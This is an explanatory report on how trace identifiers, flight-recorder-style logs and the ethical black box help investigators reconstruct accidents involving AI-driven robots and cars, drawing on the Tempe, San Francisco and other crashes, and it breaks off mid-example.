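# Trace Identifiers and Accident Reconstruction in AI-Driven Physical Systems

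## What does an investigator need to know after an AI-driven machine causes harm?

Accident reconstruction uses records, physical evidence and testimony to establish what happened in an accident and why. When AI runs the machine, such as a warehouse robot, an automated car or a care robot, much of what investigators need to reconstruct happened in software. For example, a model interpreted an instruction, a planner picked a route, and a controller turned the route into motor speeds. Those steps leave no physical marks, so an investigator depends on what the machine recorded about them. One way to make these records usable is to include a trace identifier, a unique value that the system creates together with the originating request, which is the instruction, schedule or trigger, from a person or software, that starts a task. The system then copies the identifier into every record that follows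 from that request, down to the wheel sensor readings.

In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues take three questions from established practice in fields such as aviation and healthcare: what happened, why it happened, and what to change to prevent it from happening again. For a machine with several layers of software, even the first question needs to be broken down into more specific ones.

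### From the instruction to the wheels

At its simplest, a robot collects sensor data, passes them through a decision process and sends commands to its motors. In current machines, the decision process has layers. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review, uses the example of a robot in a warehouse aisle. With a few details added, the example shows how one request moves down through these layers.

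A person or the warehouse's scheduling software issues the instruction "move to the target pallet". A model interprets the words and matches them to an object in the camera image or on the map. The planner then produces a plan, an ordered list of steps toward the goal, with a version number that changes whenever the robot replans. For each step, the software picks a skill, which is a ready-made behaviour such as following an aisle or docking with a pallet. The skill issues commands, in this case a target speed, and the motor controllers turn them into movement. Throughout, the robot records telemetry (positions, speeds, forces and camera frames). Some of these measurements directly update the map that the robot uses for its next decision.

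Some machines do not separate the layers. A vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, can do this without producing a plan that an investigator could read later.

Suppose the robot hits a worker who steps out from behind a stack of goods. An error in any one layer could have led to the collision.

| Layer | Its part in the pallet task | An error that ends in the same collision |
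|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Names the goal | The scheduler sends the robot into an aisle that people are using |
| Interpretation | Matches "target pallet" to an object | The model picks a similar pallet on the far side of a walkway |
| Plan | Sets the route | The planner takes a shortcut through a restricted zone |
| Skill | Supplies a behaviour for each step | The software selects open-floor driving where the robot should creep |
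| Command | Sets the target speed | A mix-up of units doubles the speed |
| Movement | Turns and brakes the wheels | The wheels slip on a wet floor |
| Telemetry | Updates the map | A blocked camera leaves the worker off the map |

Errors also combine. In Or's version a stale map makes the aisle look clear, and the planner proposes a shortcut because it leads to the pallet. A filter for harmful instructions lets the request through, since there is nothing malicious about going to a pallet. The motor controller accepts the speed because it relies on the same stale map. The distance that the robot needs in order to stop is

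d_stop = vτ + v²/(2a) + d_margin

where v is its speed, τ the delay between sensing and acting, a the braking deceleration and d_margin a safety margin. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s, braking of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, that comes to 0.95 m. If goods block the view and only 0.8 m of clearance is reliable, the robot should not drive at that speed. Yet no component crashes and no error message appears, which is why Or calls this a silent failure. The example is a constructed one, in a review that Or published under the name of the company he runs, and it carries no information about how often such chains occur. It does show that the planner, the filter and the controller can each behave as built while the robot drives into somebody.

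The fault may also originate long before the harm. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in software agents, separately labels the event where a fault originates, the event that activates it and the first visible deviation. In one constructed case, a component picks up a reference to the wrong database record, which has no effect for several steps. The software then uses the reference and successfully updates Record B instead of Record A, and only the final check exposes the mismatch. A physical counterpart would be a wrong entry in a stock list in the morning that leads to a collision in the afternoon. An investigator with only the last few seconds of data would see the robot driving competently to the wrong place, but not the entry that sent it there.

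### What the investigation has to establish

For the worker in the aisle, the investigator needs answers to six questions:

- Who, or which program, asked the robot for what?
- What did the system perceive? This means the map and camera frames that fed the decision, which may differ from what was really in the aisle.
- What did it choose, and which versions of the model, the rules and the plan were in force?
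- What did it command, and did a safety layer change the command on its way to the motors?
- What did the machine do?
- What did the surroundings do, people included?

Investigators can easily overlook the question of which software or policy version a machine was running. ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, is open-source software that connects a robot's components by messages and includes a tool for recording them. In *The accountability gap in ROS2*, a discussion among robot developers on the Open Robotics forum, the developer who started the thread complained that these recordings capture what a robot did, but engineers have to reconstruct the reasons by hand. The same developer later asked whether an operator could take a decision logged at 14:32:07 and recover which version of the safety policy was on the robot and which rule fired. Another participant objected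 that linking rules to behaviour is ordinary requirements traceability, for which tools already exist. The reply was that those tools work at design time, while the gap is at run time. That distinction is valid, because proof that version 4 of a policy is sound does not help much if nobody can show that version 4 was running.

An investigator also needs to know whether a command was changed on its way to the motors. One developer in the discussion posted a sample record from a guard, a small program that sits between the planner and the wheels. The record shows that the planner requested 0.8 m/s and the guard sent 0.0, and it lists wheel slip as the main cause. Without an entry like that, an investigator knows that the robot stopped but has to guess why.

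Participants were pessimistic about explaining why a neural network produced one output and not another. One thought it hard if not impossible, and the developer who opened the discussion largely agreed. Investigators can answer the six questions without that explanation. They need only know what went into the network, what came out and which version was running, all of which a machine can record.

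Investigators often have to look outside the machine for evidence about its surroundings. Winfield and colleagues describe a fictional case in which an elderly woman, Rose, slips from a chair in her kitchen and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The robot carries an "ethical black box", their proposed counterpart to a flight recorder. Its data show that the connection to the home's central hub was dropping out around the time of the fall and that the navigation sensors were producing bad data, but there is no entry for the fall itself. The missing alarm also had to be explained, and an alarm that is never raised leaves no record. Much of the remaining evidence comes from interviews. A cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant every week, on the housing complex's orders, which had almost certainly damaged the sensors. Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it also worked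 through the hub and would have failed anyway. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed in one of its main duties.

### What existing recorders keep

A flight data recorder stores measurements from an aircraft's systems in a unit that can survive a crash. On newly built aircraft, it must record at least 88 parameters, and it holds 25 hours of data, according to *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, a guide from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents. The list in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* includes altitude, airspeed, the pilots' control inputs, the positions of the control surfaces and the status of the autopilot.

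An event data recorder is a vehicle device that saves a few seconds of data around a crash. *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists 15 required data elements, including speed, throttle and whether the brake was on. The pre-crash window will grow from five seconds at two samples a second to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, on a schedule that begins in September 2028 under NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026).

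Even 20 seconds of motion data does not show why a machine moved as it did. If a car holds 50 km/h until impact and never brakes, the driver may have looked away, a driver-assistance system may have mistaken a pedestrian for a shadow, or a planner may have issued a braking command that never arrived. The recording fits all three explanations equally well. NHTSA's rule does not require recorders to store the status of driver assistance. The NTSB told NHTSA that fully understanding crashes involving these systems would take more pre-crash data than the rule requires. NHTSA replied that additional elements were outside the scope of that rule and might come in a later one.

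Aviation faced a narrower form of this problem in the 1990s. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997), the recorders in two Boeing 737 accidents held too little data on the aircraft's motion and control surfaces for the NTSB to determine a probable cause. The NTSB asked for records of both the control input and the resulting surface position. Embraer, an aircraft manufacturer, objected that with conventional mechanical controls one record was enough, because the other could be calculated from it. The FAA disagreed, saying that calculated values may involve too many variables to support a finding of probable cause. The same reasoning applies to a robot, which needs separate records of its plan, its commands and its movements.

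Besides motion, airliner recorders log the autopilot's mode and, where the equipment supplies it, the altitude, speed and heading that the crew selected. But the list of parameters has no field that links one entry to another, so investigators have to match entries by time. This is manageable with one crew and one autopilot. A robot that serves many requests and replans as it drives may have several decisions active within the same second, and timestamps alone cannot show which of them moved the wheels.

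### Tying the records to the request

Operators of web services face a similar problem, because one click can set off work on many machines. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, which introduces a widely used open-source standard for instrumenting software, defines a log as a timestamped message, such as "09:14:07 speed limit lowered to 0.5 m/s", that need not belong to any particular request. A span records one operation, such as route planning, with its own identifier, a start (09:14:05.10) and an end (09:14:05.34). A parent link is the field in a span that identifies the operation that started it, so the span for driving down the aisle would list route planning as its parent. A trace is all the records that carry one trace identifier, and the links between them. Telemetry from a machine consists of measurements like "left wheel, 1.18 m/s, 09:14:07.02".

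For the pallet task, with shortened identifiers, the spans of one trace might look like this:

```
trace  span  parent  operation                             start        end
4f2a   01    none    request: move to the target pallet    09:14:04.90  09:14:08.10
4f2a   02    01      plan, version 3: shortcut, aisle 4    09:14:05.10  09:14:05.34
4f2a   03    02      skill: follow aisle                   09:14:05.35  09:14:08.10
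4f2a   04    03      command: 1.2 m/s                      09:14:06.80  09:14:08.10
```

The request has no parent, which marks it as the start of the trace. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* follows the same convention. If the wheel-speed reading carries the pair 4f2a and 04, an investigator can start at the moment of impact and work back from the command to the skill, the plan and the request without relying on timestamps to connect them.

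*DeepInsight* (2026) describes an evaluation system for robots in which each event records its own identifier and its parent's. An engineer can therefore trace a balance fault back through the control decision and the policy's output to the language-model call that produced the plan. All the subsystems in *DeepInsight* use the same event format, but a deployed robot with parts from several suppliers may not have a common format.

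Links break wherever a component fails to pass on the identifier. If the motor controller's message format has no field for it, the wheel data arrive without the identifier, and the investigator has to go back to matching timestamps at the layer where the harm occurred.

A complete chain of parent links can still mislead about causes, because the links record only which operation started which. In the pallet trace, they lead from the wheels back to a harmless request. The stale map that caused the damage in Or's example does not appear among the parents, because it was an input to the plan and did not start any of the operations.

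Records can be missing altogether. If the trace contains no command to brake, the system may never have issued one, or the component that issued it may have lost power before writing the entry. These explanations involve different faults, but the trace would look the same in either case.

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone has altered the records. The company that operates the robot usually holds its logs and has a stake in what they show. The developer who opened the ROS 2 discussion imagines a safety officer arriving after a mobile robot has hit a pedestrian. The officer asks for the exact policy that was running, the rule that fired, and proof that nobody modified either one after the incident. The developer notes that if the operator has a log file and a spreadsheet, the officer has to take the operator's word that neither was changed.

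## What did recorded data show in past accidents, and what was missing?

Investigators have reconstructed some accidents in fine detail without trace identifiers, using logs that developers kept for their own engineering work. Other cases depended on evidence that no machine had recorded, or on data that people requested but could not get.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The software logged the objects it detected, how it classified them, where it expected them to go and what it planned to do. The sequence in the table comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated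 Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). "Other" was the software's label for an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
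| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and next lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way | Steering plan fails; holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
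| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car first detected the woman from more than 100 metres away but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The label changes also made its predictions worse, because the software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions and discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. As the woman walked steadily towards the car's lane, the software therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object that was standing still beside the lane, or as a vehicle driving along the next one.

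At 1.2 seconds the software detected an emergency, which Uber had defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency the software held back braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over, because Uber was worried about false alarms. It did not warn her when this delay began. After the delay, the software could brake up to its limit only if this would prevent the collision altogether. It calculated that braking that hard would not, so it issued the alert and began the gradual slowdown.

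The car slowed from 44.6 to 40.5 mph between 2.5 and 0.2 seconds before impact because its software had planned, 3.6 seconds before impact, to slow down for a right turn at the next junction. The NTSB could tell this because Uber's log contained the plan as well as the motion. From speed data alone, the slowdown would have looked like a late reaction to the pedestrian.

The investigators also used records to check what people told them. The operator said she had been attending to the tablet she used to view the route and enter notes in Uber's software. The tablet's data showed no interaction in the 19 minutes before impact. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and for about five of the last six seconds before impact. A camera had earlier filmed her putting her phone there, out of its view.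 The pedestrian appears in the forward-facing video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see considerably further than the footage suggested.

Nearly all the data on the software came from Uber. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber supplied a summary and, on request, a playback of the sensor data. Volvo's standard control modules separately stored 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, which agreed with Uber's figures on the vehicle's motion. The Volvo data could not be used to check the software's classifications, which only Uber's system had recorded.

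The software generated its slowdown plan 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator took the wheel 0.18 seconds later. Because of a slight communication delay, the data do not show whether the car had started to carry out the plan when the operator took the wheel.

Two companies used the data to estimate what other software would have done. Volvo simulated how its factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off while Uber's own system drove, would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the others, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version of its software from September 2018 and reported that it would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Both companies had an interest in the results. Uber could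 run its test only because it had kept the sensor data.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Investigators needed the driving software's log to confirm or rule out possible causes, but the log contained nothing about how Uber trained and supervised its staff.

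### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then set off again, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash. Cruise (2024) submitted the law firm's report and a redacted copy of Exponent's analysis to the California Public Utilities Commission.

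Exponent's engineers spent several days at Cruise going frame by frame through the car's perception, prediction and planning data. The car had begun tracking the pedestrian 38.3 seconds before it hit her, under the number 138048784, and had classified her correctly. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that this was also the last moment at which a braking request could have prevented contact. The car started braking 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent thought that a human driver would probably not have avoided her either. It did not calculate how much less severe the impact would have been if the car had braked earlier.

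The car stopped about 1.8 seconds after contact, then pulled forward, reaching 7.7 mph. Exponent traced this movement to two errors. The first was in how the software classified the collision. Cruise explained in the recall filing published by NHTSA that a collision-detection subsystem determined whether the car pulled over or stayed put, based on factors such as the impact's location and apparent severity. That subsystem was using a track that no longer matched the pedestrian's real position, and it wrongly registered a side collision, so the car tried to pull over. The second error was in the map. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed where it was, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop.

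The car stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software classified the mismatch as a malfunction and triggered an immediate stop, without recognising that there was a person under the car.

The number 138048784 loosely resembles a trace identifier, but it identified a tracked object rather than a request. It was no help after the impact, because the software briefly detected the pedestrian's legs but did not classify or track them. Its object data for the pullover therefore contain no pedestrian, although her legs are visible throughout in footage from a left-side camera.

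Outsiders cannot check all of this. In a 2024 commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that the published Exponent analysis is heavily redacted and that the firm is known for working with defendants. Whole pages on the car's response after the collision are blank in the public version, although the summary gives the conclusions.

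Cruise's trouble with regulators came from a different set of records. Within minutes of the crash, the company had a 14-second clip that showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian but did not show the pullover. In exchange for a copy, police let Cruise take the car instead of impounding it. Shortly after midnight, Cruise's press team drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, not yet knowing that this was false. The full 45-second video, with nine camera views, became available at 2:14 a.m., but the system alerted nobody until 6:28, when it had finished uploading the rest of the car's data.

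Cruise met several regulators later that day. By then more than 100 employees had learned that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but nobody volunteered this in the first meetings. Quinn Emanuel concluded on the balance of the evidence that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video for the regulators, but that a poor internet connection had interfered. A forensic review could not establish which video the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. Cruise's incident database logged which employees had opened it, but not which photographs or videos they had viewed. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, so their account of the meetings comes only from Cruise's side.

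### Key Largo, Santa Monica and a shopping mall

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the parties disputed whether detailed crash data still existed. In 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged ran through the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash, and that an expert for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's computer. The car had also sent the data to Tesla's servers shortly after the crash. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable and awarded about $243 million in damages against it.

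The NTSB is still investigating a collision on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The agency's preliminary notice, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), draws on video from a school surveillance camera and the car's own cameras. The child got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her. The NTSB did not report when the software detected her, how it classified her or when it decided to brake. The same kinds of detail explained the Tempe crash, and without them nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the Waymo car reacted as early as it could have. According to the notice, a remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions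 to move to the kerb.

For robots outside the car industry, even basic facts about accidents are hard to find. In their paper on robot accident investigation, Winfield and colleagues mention a security robot that bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall, an accident they know of only because the national press reported it. They cite no investigation and no log from the robot. They searched the US workplace-safety regulator's accident records since 1984 for the word "robot" and found 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal. A Finnish study they cite examined 25 severe accidents with robots or similar machines and found that only about a fifth happened while the machine was running undisturbed, while many happened while somebody was fixing a problem. To reconstruct an accident of that kind, an investigator would need a log of the robot's program and also a record of who had stepped into the work area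 and what they were trying to fix.

### The ethical black box

In 2017, the British researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed the ethical black box, the recorder in the story of Rose and her care robot. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea into a draft open standard. The box stores sensor readings, the motor positions or speeds the robot commanded, the values the motors actually reached, and the robot's decisions, ideally with reasons. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

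The draft defines three types of record. A single metadata record (MD) identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a person responsible for it. A single "data data" record (DD) gives the number of stored entries and the dates and times of the oldest and newest. Robot data records (RD) hold everything that happens during operation. When the memory is full, each new RD record overwrites the oldest one. A box that held 400 records, as in the draft's sample, would cover less than seven minutes if it wrote one every second.

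For the warehouse robot and its pallet, part of an RD record might look like this:

```
RD
ebbT  09:14:06:800                  time on the recorder's clock
botT  09:14:06:790                  time on the robot's clock
txtC  move to the target pallet     text command received
decC  0012:follow aisle, path clear decision code and reason
actD  001:+0001.20                  value demanded of motor 1
actV  001:+0001.18                  value motor 1 reached
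```

The draft covers several of the questions an investigator would ask, and it separates demanded from actual values, a precaution the FAA insisted on for aircraft. But it makes the robot's version number and every sensor, command and decision field optional, so a recorder could comply without recording any decisions.

The draft also has no field for a request identifier or a parent link. A manufacturer could put an identifier in the field reserved for manufacturer-specific data, but the draft does not specify one, and another manufacturer's robot might not be able to interpret it.

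### A staged accident with an exoskeleton

The researchers have tested the box in mock accidents, which some volunteers act out and others investigate. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one staged at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in February 2024. The machine was a 6.2 kg powered frame for the arms that helps its wearer lift. It picks up electrical signals from the upper-arm muscles and uses them to control motors at the elbows. Once a second, the recorder stored twelve values. Six came from the muscle sensors and the decisions based on them, and the other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

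In the story, Paul wears the exoskeleton to lift boxes in a warehouse while Mike scans the labels and supervises him. They argue and then scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the machine's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Mike goes home, and Paul carries on alone, against his manager's advice and without waiting for a replacement supervisor. A box falls on his face and knocks him out. He later says he tried to protect himself but the exoskeleton kept him from moving his arms. The manager suspects Paul was still upset and made a wrong movement.

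Other volunteers played the second supervisor, the senior manager, a paramedic and an expert from the manufacturer. Except for the man playing Paul, who needed to know he was safe, they learned only their own parts and improvised the rest. The two investigators arrived after the enactment, knowing only the type of robot involved. They inspected the scene and the machine, interviewed everyone and then read the log.

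Every value in the log dropped to zero when Paul fell, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that his exoskeleton had lost power, which explained why he could not move. They were right, since the organisers had planned the power cut. The paper calls the zeros unambiguous evidence, which seems too strong, because a failure in the recorder, or in the wireless link to the laptop that stored the data, might have produced the same zeros. But Paul had described the suit locking up, and in the scenario the paramedic cannot move his arm because the exoskeleton is stiff. Those accounts fit a loss of power much better than a recording fault.

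The investigators could not determine from the log whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which is evidence in Paul's favor, although a person can push with a shoulder while keeping the elbows still. A fault that day had also kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log, so the investigators could not tell whether Paul had tried to use the exoskeleton, and they reported low confidence. Even with working sensors, the sampling would have been a weakness because a shove can last less than a second.

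The investigators could learn the rest only from witnesses, who said that there had been an argument, that the manager had advised Paul to stop, and that nobody was supervising him when the box fell. The investigators used both the recorded data and the witness accounts to answer their third standard question, what to change. They recommended keeping co-workers at a safe distance, making a manager's order to stop work binding, preventing the suit from freezing under load when power fails, and adding an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

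This was a single enactment run by the recorder's developers, with no second team working from witness statements alone for comparison, so it cannot show how much the recorder improves investigations in general. It is still a fair trial of the method, and the unplanned sensor fault made it more realistic.

### What a carried identifier would have changed

The NTSB's account of Tempe and the published part of Exponent's analysis both reconstruct events to fractions of a second, and neither describes a trace identifier. Several conditions made reconstruction easier. In each case a single company had built the driving system, and investigators could line up its perceptions, predictions and plans by time. Each car was driving one route, not serving several requests at once, and engineers who knew the software were available to explain it. An identifier would have saved the investigators some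 work but would probably not have changed their main findings.

In the Tempe crash, the slowdown for the right turn and the slowdown for the pedestrian came from different plans. If the brake controller had stored the identifier of the plan behind each command it carried out, investigators might have been able to tell whether it had begun acting on the later plan before the operator took the wheel.

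In San Francisco, a parent link would have connected the pullover directly to the mistaken side-collision finding that triggered it. The mislabelled lane edge, like the stale map in Or's example, would not have appeared among the parents. In Santa Monica, an identifier could connect the remote agent's directions to the car's later move to the kerb and distinguish that move from the drive before the crash. The ethical black box would gain the most, because under its draft standard investigators have little besides recorded times for linking a decision to a command.

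Trace identifiers would not have resolved the warehouse scuffle. The exoskeleton takes its requests from the wearer's muscle signals, and the recorder lost that data. The log also showed no arm movement, so there was no later entry that could have carried an identifier. An identifier also would not have helped the NTSB determine where the operator in Tempe was looking, or helped Quinn Emanuel determine which video the regulators saw. In the Tesla case, the plaintiffs had to obtain the file before they could use any data in it.

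## How does a request identifier travel through decisions, plans and commands?

Engineers first attached identifiers to requests in internet services. *X-Trace* (Fonseca, Porter and colleagues, 2007) uses Wikipedia as an example. In June 2006 the site ran on 33 web caches, four load balancers, 105 web servers and 14 database servers. If a user edited a page, reloaded it and still saw the old text, any of several caches could be at fault, and administrators had no common way to find the right logs or match the entries in them.

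Their remedy was to put a task identifier in the request itself. Every program or device that handled the request copied the identifier into whatever it sent on, gave its own operation an identifier and added a link to its parent operation. The log reports took a separate route so that a network failure that stopped the request would not also stop the reports about it. A separate route for logs also makes sense in a robot, where a motor controller may lose power in a collision.

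Fonseca and colleagues acknowledged three limits of their method. Developers had to modify every protocol on a request's path, and tracing worked less well where only some components took part. The method could not naturally represent several requests that merge into one.

Google made copying identifiers almost automatic by building it into the few shared libraries that nearly all its programs used to run threads, postpone work and call other machines. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system, which had been running for more than two years. If a program postponed a job, the library stored the identifiers with the job and restored them when it ran, so most programmers did not have to think about tracing. Even so, 73 applications out of thousands needed some manual work, and a few used communication libraries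 that Dapper did not cover. Few robots have libraries common to all their software, because a typical robot combines an open-source navigation package, motor drivers from a supplier and perhaps a model in the cloud.

### The standard format

For components from different makers to pass on an identifier, they have to agree on how to write it. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a recommendation from the main standards body for the web, defines a short line of text that accompanies each web request:

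```
00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

| Field | Sample value | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 00 | 1 byte | The edition of the format |
| Trace identifier | 4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736 | 16 bytes | The same in every record of the trace |
| Parent identifier | 00f067aa0ba902b7 | 8 bytes | The operation that sent this request |
| Flags | 01 | 1 byte | The sender may have recorded its part, since many services record only a sample of traces |

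A sixteen-byte trace identifier has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so components can pick identifiers at random, as W3C recommends, with no central authority and almost no risk of duplicates. W3C forbids personal information in the line that carries the identifier, so the requester's name belongs in the record of the request.

Suppose the warehouse robot's planner receives the line above along with the instruction to move to the target pallet. It handles the line in four steps:

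1. It extracts the trace identifier and the parent identifier and checks that both are valid.
2. It opens a child span for route planning, with a new identifier such as b7ad6b7169203331. The span keeps the trace identifier and lists 00f067aa0ba902b7 as its parent.
3. It adds the trace identifier and its own span identifier to anything it logs while planning.
4. When it hands the plan on, it sends a new line with the same trace identifier and its own span identifier in the parent field:

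```
00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

The next component does the same. Engineers call this context propagation.

If the line is missing or damaged, W3C's procedure is to create a new trace identifier and continue. That suits a web service, which should keep answering requests. In a robot, it could leave an investigator with a trace that looks complete but begins at the planner, with no sign that it continues an earlier one. Some services also restart traces deliberately at the boundary with another company, for privacy.

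### Adding the identifier to robot messages

W3C defined its format only for HTTP, the protocol of the web, and ROS 2 components mostly communicate through services, actions and topics. A service returns one response to each request. An action is a longer job, such as driving to a position, with a goal, progress reports and a result. A topic is a named channel for publish-subscribe messaging, in which senders post messages and any number of receivers read them.

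An engineer who signs himself Sergei, in the forum post *ROS2 x OpenTelemetry*, released a library called ros-opentelemetry that carries trace identifiers in ROS 2 messages. ROSCon's *ROS-OPENTELEMETRY*, the slides for his conference talk, include an action goal with one added field:

```
RobotTarget[] targets
ros_opentelemetry_interfaces/TraceMetadata trace_metadata
```

Before sending the goal, the first component calls a function that writes its current trace context into that field. The receiving component calls a second function to read the context, attaches it to the code that handles the goal, and opens a span. The library can also put the trace and span identifiers at the start of each log line, so an engineer can go directly from a failed span to the messages the component wrote at the time.

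This approach requires developers to add the field to every message type that should carry it and then rebuild the components that use those types, which they cannot do for a supplier's closed component. Sergei calls the library production-grade, but his post gives no measurements of how much it slows a robot down or how often context gets lost. He says it covers topics. In *How to Implement End-to-End Tracing in ROS 2 (Nav2) with OpenTelemetry*, another developer had traced services and actions but found topics difficult because several receivers may process the same message.

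Small controllers may not have the capacity to run tracing software. The OPC Foundation, which maintains the OPC UA standard for industrial equipment, allows for this in *Annex C OpenTelemetry Mapping (Normative)*. Devices can keep simpler log and trace records, which an operator can import into OpenTelemetry afterwards. OpenTelemetry's 16-byte identifier then covers all the actions that follow from a client's request.

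### From request to command

A trace identifier shows that a command belongs to the pallet request. It does not show whether the command came from the first plan or the fourth, or from a first or second try. For that, the robot needs narrower identifiers beneath the trace identifier. A scheme for the pallet task could look like this:

| Level | Example | Gets a new value when | Its record holds |
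|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 4f2a | Somebody or something starts a task | Exact instruction, who or what issued it, on whose authority, any restrictions |
| Plan version | v3 | The planner changes the steps | Model and software versions, map and camera inputs, reason for the change, approvals |
| Step | v3, step 2 | The robot moves to the next step | Skill and its version, target, conditions for success |
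| Attempt | v3, step 2, attempt 1 | The software tries the step again | What changed since the last try, start and end, result |
| Command | v3, step 2, attempt 1, command 7 | A controller receives a new instruction | Value requested, value sent after safety checks, limits in force |

*RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division in software that sits between a robot's models and its skills. The software gives separate identifiers to the whole task, each stage and each attempt at a stage, and it numbers each version of the robot's progress record.

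The request record should keep the exact instruction because software tends to shorten it along the way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that intermediate agents may discard or summarise the task and the limits that a person approved. "Fetch the pallet, but stay out of aisle 4 until noon" can reach the planner as "fetch the pallet", with the trace identifier intact but the restriction missing. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, adds that a trace must distinguish the user from the agent that acts for the user. If a scheduling agent sends the robot into a busy aisle on behalf of a shift manager, an entry that names only the manager would wrongly attribute the choice of aisle to the manager.

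Wang and colleagues note that exactly replaying a model's decision about a plan requires the model's full input, the options it could choose from, its settings, its output and any random values, as well as its version number and a camera frame. They say they do not yet capture all of this at every point where a task can enter the system.

Approvals need similar detail. *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (2026) describes a log for groups of robots that can change roles. Each entry records the observation that led to the change, the robot that proposed it and how an operator countersigned it. If the entry recorded only "approved: yes", an investigator could not tell what the operator had agreed to, or on what evidence.

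Steps need conditions for success because a robot can register as "arrived" without having done the task. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a robot had to walk a circuit and come back. It started about 0.23 metres from its goal, and the software counted anything within 0.40 metres as arrival. A check of position alone would have marked the task complete before the robot moved, so the software also required a record that it had left.

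### Retries, new plans and interruptions

Suppose a box blocks aisle 3 and the robot fails twice to get past it. The planner chooses aisle 4, a supervisor stops the robot there, and later the battery runs low.

```
trace  record                                         refers to
4f2a   request: move to the target pallet             none
4f2a   plan v3, step 2, attempt 1: blocked            request
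4f2a   plan v3, step 2, attempt 2: blocked            attempt 1
4f2a   plan v4: go round by aisle 4                   v3, attempt 2
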